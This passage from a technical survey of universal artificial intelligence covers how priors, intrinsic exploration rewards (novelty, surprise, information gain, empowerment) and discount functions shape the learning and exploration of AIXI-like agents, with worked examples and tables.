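with all values taken at the start. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because it maximises the same quantity with the same weights. If AIXI plans with a suitable dogmatic prior and the measure uses another prior, its score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. The measure can also be at fault. Give a weight of 0.999 to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and the best policy at least 0.999. For some other prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. A score on this scale therefore has no meaning until someone has justified the weights.

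### Choosing a better machine

A natural reply is that these priors are artificial and that a reasonable reference machine would not produce them. One could require that the agent's machine and some standard machine $U$ can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike gives upper bounds on how long these programs need to be:

| Prior | Bits needed to run its machine on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on its machine |
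|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |
| The prior against AIXItl | $K(U)+K(\text{arithmetic})+O(1)$ | 0 |

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description on $U$, and $O(1)$ is a fixed constant. The requirement would exclude an indifference prior for a lifetime of a million steps, which needs a million bits in one direction. It does little to exclude dogmatic priors, because for $\varepsilon=0.01$ seven bits are enough in one direction, and a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds very little in the other. Those seven bits can determine what an agent does for the rest of its life, whereas they raise the bound on a predictor's errors by seven.

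The requirement also presupposes a standard machine, so it only replaces one choice of machine with another. In 2010, Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary machines are harmless. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness turned the measure into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple universal machine called BF. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. BF was the first and only machine they tried, which they take as a hopeful sign that it isn't special. The test supports the measure more than it supports AIXI, because it used the machine to score agents, not to supply the beliefs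 of an agent that plans with them perfectly.

### Exploring in spite of the prior

The other reply is to keep the prior and add exploration. Under a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one in a hundred of Thompson sampling's draws is an ordinary environment. If a different action is optimal in that environment, the agent departs from the policy, and the next rewards show whether the threat was real. If each draw lasts 459 steps, the first departure takes about 46,000 steps on average, or longer if obedience is also optimal in some ordinary environments. BayesExp departs at the latest when its exploration threshold falls below about 0.08 bits, the information it expects to gain from learning whether the threat is real.

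Exploration makes the prior's influence temporary, but it requires a test that the agent believes is 99% likely to ruin it. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If departing from the policy favoured by the dogmatic prior really does end all reward, the dogmatic agent is right and exploring is ruinous, as in the problem of the two doors. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent relies on a similar fear for its safety, but it fears departing from the behaviour of trusted mentors rather than from an arbitrary policy.

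### When the true world is not on the list

A dogmatic prior still gives the true environment a positive weight, and the agent's predictions about what happens under its own policy come true. If the true environment is not among those the agent considers, even these predictions can fail.

Suppose lever A always pays 0.7, and lever B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent considers only two possibilities for B's probability, 0.8 and 0.2, and initially thinks them equally likely. After 100 pulls of B with 60 successes, the odds in favour of 0.8 are $4^{20}$ to 1, about a trillion to one. The agent therefore prefers B to A and loses 0.1 per step on average, and further pulls of B tend to make it more certain that the probability is 0.8.

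AIXI's long list does not fully avoid this, because it contains only computable worlds. No program can compute AIXI, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not on the list. We might try adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's list, but this changes the first agent's beliefs and perhaps its behaviour, which may then no longer be on the second agent's list. Correcting that list can change the second agent's behaviour in turn, and so on. We need a list that already contains the agents that plan with it.

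*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two ways to construct such lists for agents that are part of their world. The candidates are *universes*, which predict the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent also updates its beliefs on its own actions. If the true universe, which includes the agent, has positive weight, the agent's predictions of its actions and observations converge to the truth with probability 1. One construction uses a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device in Kim and Lee's proof for AIQI. The other uses a universal predictor that the programs on its own list can consult. Both constructions solve the problem for ideal agents but don't provide a program we can run.

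The longer list of possible universes does not correct a bad prior. The paper adapts the dogmatic construction to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and predict their own behaviour after that. For a suitable reference machine, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never comes to act optimally, even judged by its own beliefs, although the true universe is on its list. This refutes a conjecture about Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. Agents that plan ever further ahead avoid this failure, but they approach the best response to their own beliefs, and those beliefs may still be dogmatic. The paper acknowledges that its simplicity prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

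### An agent smaller than its world

A real agent also cannot store a description of everything around it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a finite automaton that runs inside a larger computation. One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent's memory occupies a finite number of cells. With ten two-valued cells, it has at most 1,024 internal states. More memory helps, but the world remains larger, and there are always patterns of behaviour that an agent of a given size cannot produce.

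They give up the aim of converging on a correct model and propose another objective, *interactivity*:

$$\mathbb{I}=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

"Future" and "past" refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs, and $K$ is again the length of the shortest program. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. The definition uses the world itself as the reference machine. This is a principled choice, but an agent that needs a prior before it knows its world cannot use it.

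$K$ is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. Their agent tries to make the difference large between the errors of a predictor that stops learning and those of one that continues. They prove that such an agent is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the objective, which is zero for a predictor that no longer changes. It does not show that a reward-maximising agent must keep learning.

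Their experiment had no outside world, and the agent observed only its own actions. Policies built from deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, which increased with network size, mainly with depth. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear design, collapsed and produced actions without predictable structure. This is evidence that some standard networks struggle to keep adapting. The experiment didn't measure how much reward an agent loses when all its candidates are wrong.

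### What would settle the dispute

Defenders of a natural prior need to state a condition on reference machines without first choosing a standard machine, then prove that AIXI explores enough under every machine that meets the condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a different result that holds for every machine: under a simplicity prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment are related, whichever machine defines simplicity. Nobody has such a result for exploration. Without a proof, one could repeat Legg and Veness's test on many independently chosen machines, using each machine both to supply planning agents' beliefs and to score the agents.

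When the list of candidate worlds is incomplete, we lack a bound on the agent's loss based on how far the true world is from the nearest candidate. In the example with levers A and B, the nearest candidate is wrong by 0.2 and the agent loses 0.1 per step. In a world with traps, a much smaller error could make the agent lose everything, so the bound would also have to account for which mistakes can't be undone.

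An agent that obeys a dogmatic prior cannot learn from its own record whether the threat is real, but it could learn this by watching a mentor. If the mentor departs from the policy and continues to receive rewards, the agent can discard every twin without taking the risk itself. But the mentor must have independent grounds for thinking the departure is safe.

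## What should count as useful exploration?

An agent can correct a bad prior only through experiences that test it, so it matters which experiences the agent seeks. A Bayes-optimal agent values information by the reward it expects the information to bring. If the agent has no reward to pursue yet, or if its designer doesn't trust its estimates of future reward, the designer has to give it something else to seek. Researchers call this substitute an *intrinsic reward* because the agent calculates it from its own experience and beliefs. BayesExp and Inq use expected information gain, but there are several alternatives.

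### Novelty, surprise, information and influence

The simplest intrinsic reward is for novelty. After $N(e)$ sightings of an observation $e$, the agent receives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(e)+1}$ for the next one. The reward is 1 for the first sighting and 0.1 for the hundredth. In rich environments almost nothing recurs exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2016 to infer an effective count from how much a predictor's probability for $e$ rises after one more sighting.

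The surprise reward for an observation $e$ after the history $h$ is $-\log_2\xi(e\mid h)$, where $\xi(e\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent's mixture assigned to $e$ given $h$. An observation with probability 1/2 gives a reward of one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 gives ten bits. A bounded variant uses $-\xi(e\mid h)$ as the reward instead.

Information gain rewards the agent for how far an observation moves its posterior, measured by relative entropy as before. Some papers instead use the decrease in the posterior's entropy. The two measures have the same expected value, although a single observation can raise the entropy by making the agent doubt something it was nearly sure of.

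*Empowerment* pays for influence over future observations. Suppose the agent fixes a sequence $U$ of $n$ actions in advance and then looks only at the last observation, $Y_n$. Its empowerment is

$$C_n=\max_{p(U)} I(U;Y_n)$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that $Y_n$ reveals about $U$, and the maximum is over ways of choosing $U$ at random. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives one bit of empowerment, and it still gives one bit after the agent has understood it completely.

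### Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

In 2011 Orseau defined *knowledge-seeking agents*, which plan like AIXI but maximise surprise, or its bounded variant, instead of reward. In 2013 he, Lattimore and Hutter added a version that maximises information gain. Aslanides argues that these agents are worth studying because they are purely exploratory, don't depend on an arbitrary reward signal, and don't have to trade off exploration against exploitation.

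Expected surprise splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e)=\underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}}_{\text{expected information gain}}+\underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\Big(-\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\nu(e)\Big)}_{\text{expected noise}}$$

The noise term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. Suppose a lever pays out with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. The first pull has an expected surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits are information and 0.72 bits are noise. After many pulls the agent knows which kind of lever it has, so the information term is close to zero, but each pull still has an expected surprise of 0.72 bits. A detuned television is worse, because an agent that seeks surprise can watch it forever, seeing a new and improbable picture at every step but learning nothing.

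In deterministic environments the noise term is zero, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal by their own measures in all deterministic computable environments. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed to learn only the value of its own policy. Good predictions do not require certainty about the environment. Some hypothesis like Aslanides's example, that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, always survives the evidence.

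### When an environment may stop

Surprise can also mislead an agent even when its observations contain no noise. Leike gives an example with two equally likely environments and two actions, in which the agent cares only about the next observation. Action $\alpha$ has a 0.1 probability of producing an observation, which is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Action $\beta$ has a 0.5 probability of producing a 0 in either environment. Otherwise, both actions end the environment and the agent observes nothing.

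The agent can learn which environment it is in only by choosing $\alpha$. Under the mixture, each of the two possible observations after $\alpha$ has probability 0.05, so the expected surprise of $\alpha$ is $2\times 0.05\times\log_2 20\approx 0.432$ bits. For $\beta$ it is $0.5\times\log_2 2=0.5$ bits. The surprise-seeking agent therefore chooses $\beta$, from which it learns nothing.

The failure comes from the missing probability, because the environment ends 90% of the time after $\alpha$ and the formula counts those cases as zero surprise. If both actions were certain to produce an observation, $\alpha$ would have an expected surprise of 1 bit and $\beta$ of 0. This matters for AIXI-like agents because their candidate environments include programs that may stop producing output. An information-seeking agent correctly chooses $\alpha$, which has an expected information gain of 0.1 bits,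 while $\beta$ has none.

### The gridworld experiments of 2016

Aslanides compared the three knowledge-seeking agents in the AIXIjs gridworlds, in what he believed were the first experiments of their kind. In one demonstration, he put a source of random observations next to the starting tile. Both surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

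The main comparison used a 10 by 10 maze without this source and with one dispenser that gave rewards at random. The reward probability, discount factor and six-step planning were the same as in the tests of Inq, and each plan used 600 sampled futures. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles the agents had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

| Agent seeks | Separate beliefs about each tile | Uncertain only about the dispenser's location |
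|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Surprise, bounded variant | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Surprise | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

The first column clearly favours information gain. The second is weaker evidence, because an agent with this simpler model has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The information-seeking agent then values all actions equally and wanders at random, which happens to take it to new tiles. The surprise-seeking agents stay on the dispenser, the only remaining source of noise. The results for the two kinds of surprise in the first column probably differ because the planner has to scale its estimates to a known range, and $-\log_2\xi$ has no upper limit.

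Staying on the dispenser also collects reward, and both surprise-seeking agents collected more than an agent that planned for reward with the same beliefs. Aslanides had expected the reward-seeking agent to do best. He gave it 2,000 sampled futures instead of 600, but got a similar result and did not explain it. The scores therefore depend on the approximations as well as on what the agents seek. Counting tiles is also a crude measure of learning, since an agent may learn nothing from a tile.

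### Whether one history can stand in for another

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose a measure that does not assume any of these rewards. They ask whether the history from one policy contains enough evidence to reproduce what another policy would have seen from the same starting point.

A *decoder* is a rule, possibly random, that turns one history into another without knowing which world is the true one. Let $E$ give the distribution of the agent's history in each world $Q$, and let $T$ do the same for the history to be reproduced. The error of the best decoder $G$ in its worst world is

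$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\sup_Q d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(Q),T(Q)\big)$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its history can reproduce any finite stretch of the other's with an error as small as we like. It explores strictly better if the reverse is false.

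If someone later uses the evidence to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, replacing the real history with a reproduction that has error 0.01 lowers the best expected payoff by at most 0.01.

The comparison begins at the first step, so it counts opportunities the agent has already thrown away, as regret does. Orseau's guarantee for information-seeking agents concerns predictions from the history the agent has reached, so it ignores those lost opportunities, as asymptotic optimality does.

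### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues apply the measure to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing digits. The agent's button determines each digit, and a fair coin determines its colour. The agent knows this rule, which is the same in every world. In both modes, every other observation shows whether the alarm is ringing.

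An agent that inspects can reproduce everything an agent in play mode would see, because it observes the same alarm signals and can simulate the display from the known rule. The reverse is impossible. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so an agent that skipped inspection can only guess the answer, with an error of 1/2 in the worst world. Inspection is therefore the better exploration, but many intrinsic rewards favour play:

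- The count bonus favours play whenever the agent plans for 64 steps or more. Over 1,000 steps, inspection earns at most about 65, while a policy that stays in play mode can earn at least 85, because the display keeps showing labels other than 0.
- Surprise and its bounded variant favour play at every discount factor, because the random colour yields one bit of surprise each time the display changes.
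- Empowerment favours play at every discount factor, because the buttons control the digit.

These results hold for every policy that maximises the reward exactly, so better training would not change them. Viteri and colleagues find similar failures for three other published objectives, each in its own small environment. One rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over states. In a three-state environment, the best policy under this objective always chooses a random move over a test that would identify the world.

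The alarm is a severe test because it measures error in the worst world. Suppose the agent thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or never ring, and halves the probability of a ring with each further step of delay. After ten silent alarm signals in play mode, it gives a later ring a probability of only 1 in 1,025. By its own beliefs it has lost almost nothing except time, and if we averaged the error over the prior, the two modes would be equivalent in the end. But the attraction to noise does not depend on whether we use the worst world or the average, and in the three-state environment the evidence is lost for good by either standard.

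### Rewards for changes in belief

All four belief-based rewards that Viteri and colleagues study favour inspection at every discount factor. They show how the rewards differ with a second example, in which the world consists of four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals three of them one after another and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the total reward for $\gamma=0.9$, where $q$ is the agent's belief before an observation and $p$ is its belief afterwards.

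| Reward | Formula | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | $\sum p\log_2(p/q)$ | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| Brier | $\sum(p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger | $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Absolute | $\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1.88 | 2.71 |

The last two favour the action that reveals less, because several small changes of belief can add up to a larger total than a single large change. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected total depends only on how concentrated the agent's beliefs are at the beginning and the end.

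For these two rewards, a policy that explores strictly better than another is also guaranteed a strictly higher total reward, provided that there are finitely many candidate worlds, actions and observations, every world has a positive prior weight, and the total is undiscounted. Having finitely many worlds matters because there is then a smallest prior weight. If that weight is 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in every world. The total is undiscounted because discounting can make an agent prefer less information sooner. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent would rather have one bit now than wait ten steps for that bit and a second one, which would together be worth only 0.70.

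The guarantee fails in the alarm example, which has infinitely many worlds. Both modes yield 2 bits in total, so undiscounted information gain does not distinguish them. The guarantee does extend to an infinite class if the class is compact and the prior has finite entropy and gives every world a positive weight. (With the Brier reward, the entropy need not be finite.) The alarm's class is not compact, because worlds with later and later alarms approach a world outside the class, in which inspection reports a future alarm that never comes. If we added that world with a positive weight, an agent that skipped inspection would stay uncertain forever, and information gain would favour inspection again.

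Viteri and colleagues also add up weighted reproduction errors to construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in any class of worlds. No algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy, even with two simple worlds. Some policies reveal the unknown bit only if a certain program halts, so calculating the score would require solving the halting problem.

The evidence that the new measure helps in practice is weak. In 18 of 22 small classes of worlds, policies that minimised average reproduction error over three steps had a lower maximum error in reproducing four-step histories than Brier policies did. But Viteri and colleagues designed this comparison after inspecting the cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten classes, their objective never beat the Brier reward and lost to it in five.

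Viteri and colleagues say that AI assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models, greatly accelerated the work and contributed to its claims, proofs, experiments and writing. The assistants also produced a formalisation in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The researchers take responsibility for any errors. They caution that a checked proof about a formula does not show that the formula matches the published method it is meant to represent.

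### The harm done while learning

None of these quantities includes the harm an agent does while it learns. One of the two doors loses the agent all future reward, but either door gives a full bit of information. Both also count as complete exploration by Viteri and colleagues' criterion, because a single reward reveals which world the agent is in and lets a decoder reproduce what lay behind the other door.

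These objectives count destruction only through the experience or influence that the agent loses. Empowerment encourages the most caution, because a broken or trapped agent can influence little, but it doesn't measure damage to anything else. In Leike's example, the information-seeking agent picks an action that ends its environment 90% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.1 bits. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an interpretation in which the probability that goes missing when an environment ends is the agent's chance of death, so the action its objective favors would kill the agent 90% of the time.

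Another AIXIjs demonstration shows when this recklessness helps. A reward-seeking agent believed that the tiles next to it were probably traps that would make it lose 5 points per step forever. It stayed in its corner, losing 1 point per step, and never found out that there were no traps. An information-seeking agent would have stepped out and learned that the tiles were safe, but it would also have stepped out if the traps had been real.

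A designer could subtract a penalty for expected harm, but the agent would then need reliable beliefs about which untried actions are harmful. Mentee, which learns from a mentor, avoids part of the problem by using information gain only to decide when to let the mentor act.

Information gain has the best record of these quantities, since it does not reward noise and has a guarantee for finite classes. However, it values all bits equally. Given a choice between reading a 20-bit serial number and a single bit that indicates which door is safe, an agent maximizing information gain would read the serial number. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two unknown bits that reveals whichever one the agent chooses, and then nothing more. Their criterion ranks no policy above any other in this case, because which bit is worth reading depends on what the agent will later have to decide.

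If the designer knows the later task, the agent can value information by the reward it will bring, and needs no separate quantity to seek. If not, an experiment could compare candidate quantities. Each agent would seek a different quantity while exploring for a fixed time without a task. The agents would then receive tasks they had not known about, and the experimenters would measure the reward they earned on those tasks and the damage they did while exploring. Researchers have already proved guarantees about reward on later tasks for *reward-free exploration* in finite Markov decision processes, but they assume that the process restarts after each episode, so no damage lasts. The comparison would also have to include environments with noise, controllable displays and irreversible choices.

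## How far ahead should the agent look?

An agent that explores gives up reward now to get reward later, so how much it should explore depends on how much weight later rewards get. In the bandit with levers A and B, the agent should try B if the discount factor is 0.9 but not if it is 0.5, even though the levers and its beliefs are the same. The agent can't learn the right discount factor by pulling levers, so its designer has to choose one. That choice also determines how serious a mistake is and which of the guarantees described so far apply.

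### What discounting is for

Discounting keeps the total reward finite, but it also gives the agent a reason to act soon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives nothing until it presses a button. If it first presses the button at step $k$, it receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$. Without discounting, an agent that lives for $m$ steps should wait until step $m$. An agent that lives forever can always do better by waiting longer, so it never presses the button and gets nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the best time to press is step 4, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ steps 10 and 11 are equally good.

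Another reason to discount is that the process may end. If it stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, a reward $k$ steps ahead arrives with probability $\gamma^k$. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the geometrically discounted sum. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of stopping after each step and an expected length of 100 steps.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, also consider a constant risk that the agent does not know. They use continuous time and write $\lambda$ for the risk per unit of time. If the agent's belief about $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, the probability that the process lasts until time $t$ is

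$$S(t)=\int e^{-\lambda t}\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\left(1+\frac{t}{\beta_0}\right)^{-\alpha_0}$$

Survival is evidence that the risk is low, so the expected risk, $\alpha_0/(\beta_0+t)$, falls with age. For $\alpha_0=2$ and $\beta_0=100$, it is 2% per step at the start and 0.2% after 900 steps. At time $t$, the agent should give a later time $u$ the weight $S(u)/S(t)$, which here is the power law $\big((100+t)/(100+u)\big)^2$. The agent looks further ahead as it gets older because it expects to survive longer. The value of a steady reward is finite only if $\alpha_0$ exceeds 1, since otherwise the expected length of life is infinite.

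This interpretation applies only when the agent's actions don't affect the chance that its run ends. If its actions could get it destroyed, as when the delivery robot takes the route through the crowd, the model of the environment should include that risk, because a discount that is the same for every route gives the robot no reason to take the safe one.

Discounting also makes learning easier. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that it reduces the error and variance that come from distant rewards, and that training can become very unstable when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each reward to 0 or 1. The unnormalised discounted total from one run then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 for $\gamma=0.9$, 3.5 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 11 for $\gamma=0.999$. The effect of an action that brings one extra point is therefore much harder to detect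 at $\gamma=0.999$ than at $\gamma=0.9$.

But a horizon that is too short can make an agent pass up a much larger reward. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested discounting in an agent that already knew its environment and so had no need to explore. It could take a reward of 4 at any step, or repeat another action for six steps in a row and receive 1,000. Over 200 steps, the agent collected 792 points with $\gamma$ at 0.4 or below and 33,000 with $\gamma$ at 0.6 or above. At 0.5 it switched between the two policies. Waiting is already worth at least about twice as much as taking the small rewards at 0.5, so errors in the planner, which sampled possible futures, probably caused the switching.

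### Four discount functions

The table follows Leike's thesis. The last two columns give the effective horizon for $\varepsilon=0.05$, which is the number of steps that hold 95% of the remaining weight. The values are for a lifetime of two million steps, a geometric factor of 0.99 and a power of 2.

| Discounting | Weight $\gamma_t$ | Remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ | Effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ | Age 100 | Age 1,000,000 |
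|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime $m$ | $1/m$ up to step $m$, then 0 | $(m-t+1)/m$ | $\lceil(m-t+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ | 1.9 million | 950,000 |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ | $\lceil\log_\gamma\varepsilon\rceil$ | 299 | 299 |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | $\approx 2e^{-\sqrt t}$ | $\approx 2\sqrt t\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)+(\ln\varepsilon)^2$ | 69 | 6,000 |
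| Power, $\beta>1$ | $t^{-\beta}$ | $\approx t^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$ | $\approx(\varepsilon^{1/(1-\beta)}-1)\,t$ | 1,900 | 19 million |

(Leike's table lacks the factor 2 in the subgeometric horizon. The factor follows from $\Gamma_t$, because the remaining weight falls to a fraction $\varepsilon$ when the square root of the agent's age has grown by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.)

The horizon of an agent with a finite lifetime shrinks as the end approaches. The geometric agent looks 299 steps ahead at every age. The power discounter looks ahead about 19 times its age, and the subgeometric agent's horizon grows with the square root of its age.

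Any fixed horizon will be too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Hutter recommends power discounting with exponent 2, which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. He defines the horizon as the time span that contains half of the remaining discount weight, and this span equals the agent's age. He likes that the designer need not fix a time scale in advance, and remarks that people of age $k$ years seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years.

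A growing horizon makes planning harder. Under geometric discounting in a Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the state, but under other discount functions it can also depend on the agent's age. Standard planning methods also rely on each round of calculation to shrink the remaining error by the factor $\gamma$. Moghimi and colleagues point out that with the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$, this factor rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth and approaches 1, so the error no longer shrinks at a fixed rate. They either plan backwards from a known end, or use the general weights up to some step and then a policy based on geometric discounting, with a bound on the resulting loss.

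### The cost of climbing out

Suppose an agent falls into a pit. It needs 1,000 steps to climb out, earns no reward while climbing, and then earns a reward of 1 at every step. Its value at the bottom is the share of discount weight that remains after 1,000 steps, $\Gamma_{t+1000}/\Gamma_t$.

For the geometric agent with $\gamma=0.99$, this share is 0.00004 at every age. Although the pit has a way out, the agent values being in it almost as little as being in a trap. It also has almost no reason to leave, since a reward of 0.0001 per step at the bottom would be enough to keep it there. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 reduces the loss from the climb to about 10% of the value, but a climb of 100,000 steps would still take away nearly everything.

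For the power discounter with exponent 2, the share of value left after the climb is $t/(t+1000)$ at age $t$. The climb therefore takes away 91% of the value at age 100, half at age 1,000 and 0.1% at age one million. The subgeometric agent takes longer to become as indifferent to the climb, losing 39% at age one million and 1.6% at age one billion.

This is why a growing horizon makes every finite communicating process recoverable, as the theorem on low regret requires. With a bounded horizon, such a process is recoverable only if the way back becomes shorter or sacrifices less reward over time, or if the agent's position doesn't affect its value.

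The horizon also affects whether an agent accepts permanent losses. With $\gamma=0.99$, losing all reward from 1,000 steps ahead onwards lowers an agent's value by at most 0.00004. A single reward of 0.005 now raises it by 0.00005, so the agent would accept the loss in exchange for that reward, even if it knew exactly what would follow. The power discounter at age one million would refuse the same trade because it would lose up to 99.9% of its value.

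### The cost of exploring for a whole horizon

A long horizon is a disadvantage in the class of all computable environments, because an asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring there for whole effective horizons. If the agent with the power discounter in the table begins such a phase at age $t$, the phase lasts about $19t$ steps. When it ends, the agent has spent 95% of its life on it. Even with a horizon that covers only half of the remaining weight, the phase is as long as the agent's whole past. This effect underlies Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$.

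Suppose an agent begins an exploration phase at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each phase lasts long enough to cover 95% of the remaining discount weight. In its first million steps, the geometric agent explores for at most about 6,000 steps and the subgeometric agent for at most about 15,000, or 1.5%. The power discounter explores at every step, because each phase is still running when the next one is due.

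Subgeometric discounting avoids both problems in the long run, because its horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age. Leike gives it as an example that satisfies the conditions of the regret theorem and keeps finite communicating processes recoverable. However, the guarantees for Inq and Mentee don't apply to it, because they require a bounded horizon, and neither do those for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which require geometric discounting.

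### Why a growing horizon helps the Bayes-optimal agent

In simpler classes of environments, an agent need not explore for a whole horizon. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon becomes asymptotically optimal in finite ergodic processes. The result requires discount weights with $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k\to 1$. Power and subgeometric discounting satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting does not because the ratio always equals $\gamma$. Hutter uses "ergodic" to mean only that some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the result covers all communicating processes.

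The policy in Hutter's proof explores again from scratch. It takes random actions for $\Delta$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that is best for those estimates. Random actions reach every state of a communicating process, so the number of trials of each action grows in proportion to $\Delta$. The estimation errors, and the loss from acting on them, shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt\Delta$.

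The random phase uses a share $1-\Gamma_{k+\Delta}/\Gamma_k$ of the remaining weight. For the power discounter at age one million, 10,000 random steps use about 1% of the weight and leave errors on the order of 1%. At age one billion, a million random steps use 0.1% and leave errors on the order of 0.1%. With $\gamma=0.99$, 100 random steps use 63% of the weight at any age and still leave errors on the order of 10%. A longer phase uses even more of the weight, and a shorter one leaves larger errors.

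So when the horizon grows, this policy eventually comes close to optimal. The self-optimising theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal agent does too, without having to carry out the crude experiment.

In the earlier bandit with a noisy lever, a player with $\gamma=0.9$ abandons lever B once its probability that B is the good lever falls to 1/17, but a player with $\gamma=0.99$ would still try B at that point. So if the first player's horizon then lengthens because its $\gamma$ rises to 0.99, it goes back to B without any new evidence.

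The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes in a large process. Hutter's lower bound on how often random actions try a given transition shrinks exponentially with the number of states. In the ring of 20 rooms with four actions, the bound is below one in a trillion, although a random walk visits all the rooms within a few hundred steps on average.

### Average reward

One can also do without a discount and judge an agent by its average reward over an endless life:

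$$U=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t$$

The limit of the average reward may not exist. If an agent receives a reward of 1 once, then 0 twice, then 1 four times, then 0 eight times and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Hutter compares this average with the limit of the discounted value as the agent ages. He proves that if both limits exist, they are equal, for every sequence of rewards and every discount function whose weights never increase. Whether they exist depends on the horizon. Suppose rewards come in runs of growing length: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average converges to 1/2, but the discounted value with $\gamma=0.99$ never converges. Once the runs are longer than 459 steps, it is above 0.99 at the start of each run of 1s and below 0.01 at the start of each run of 0s, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards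 after the current run. With power discounting with exponent 2, the discounted value converges to 1/2, because the horizon grows to include more and more runs.

In general, if the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average value does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Hutter states the exact conditions in terms of $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is closely related to the effective horizon. Under power discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does, which is part of Hutter's case for using it.

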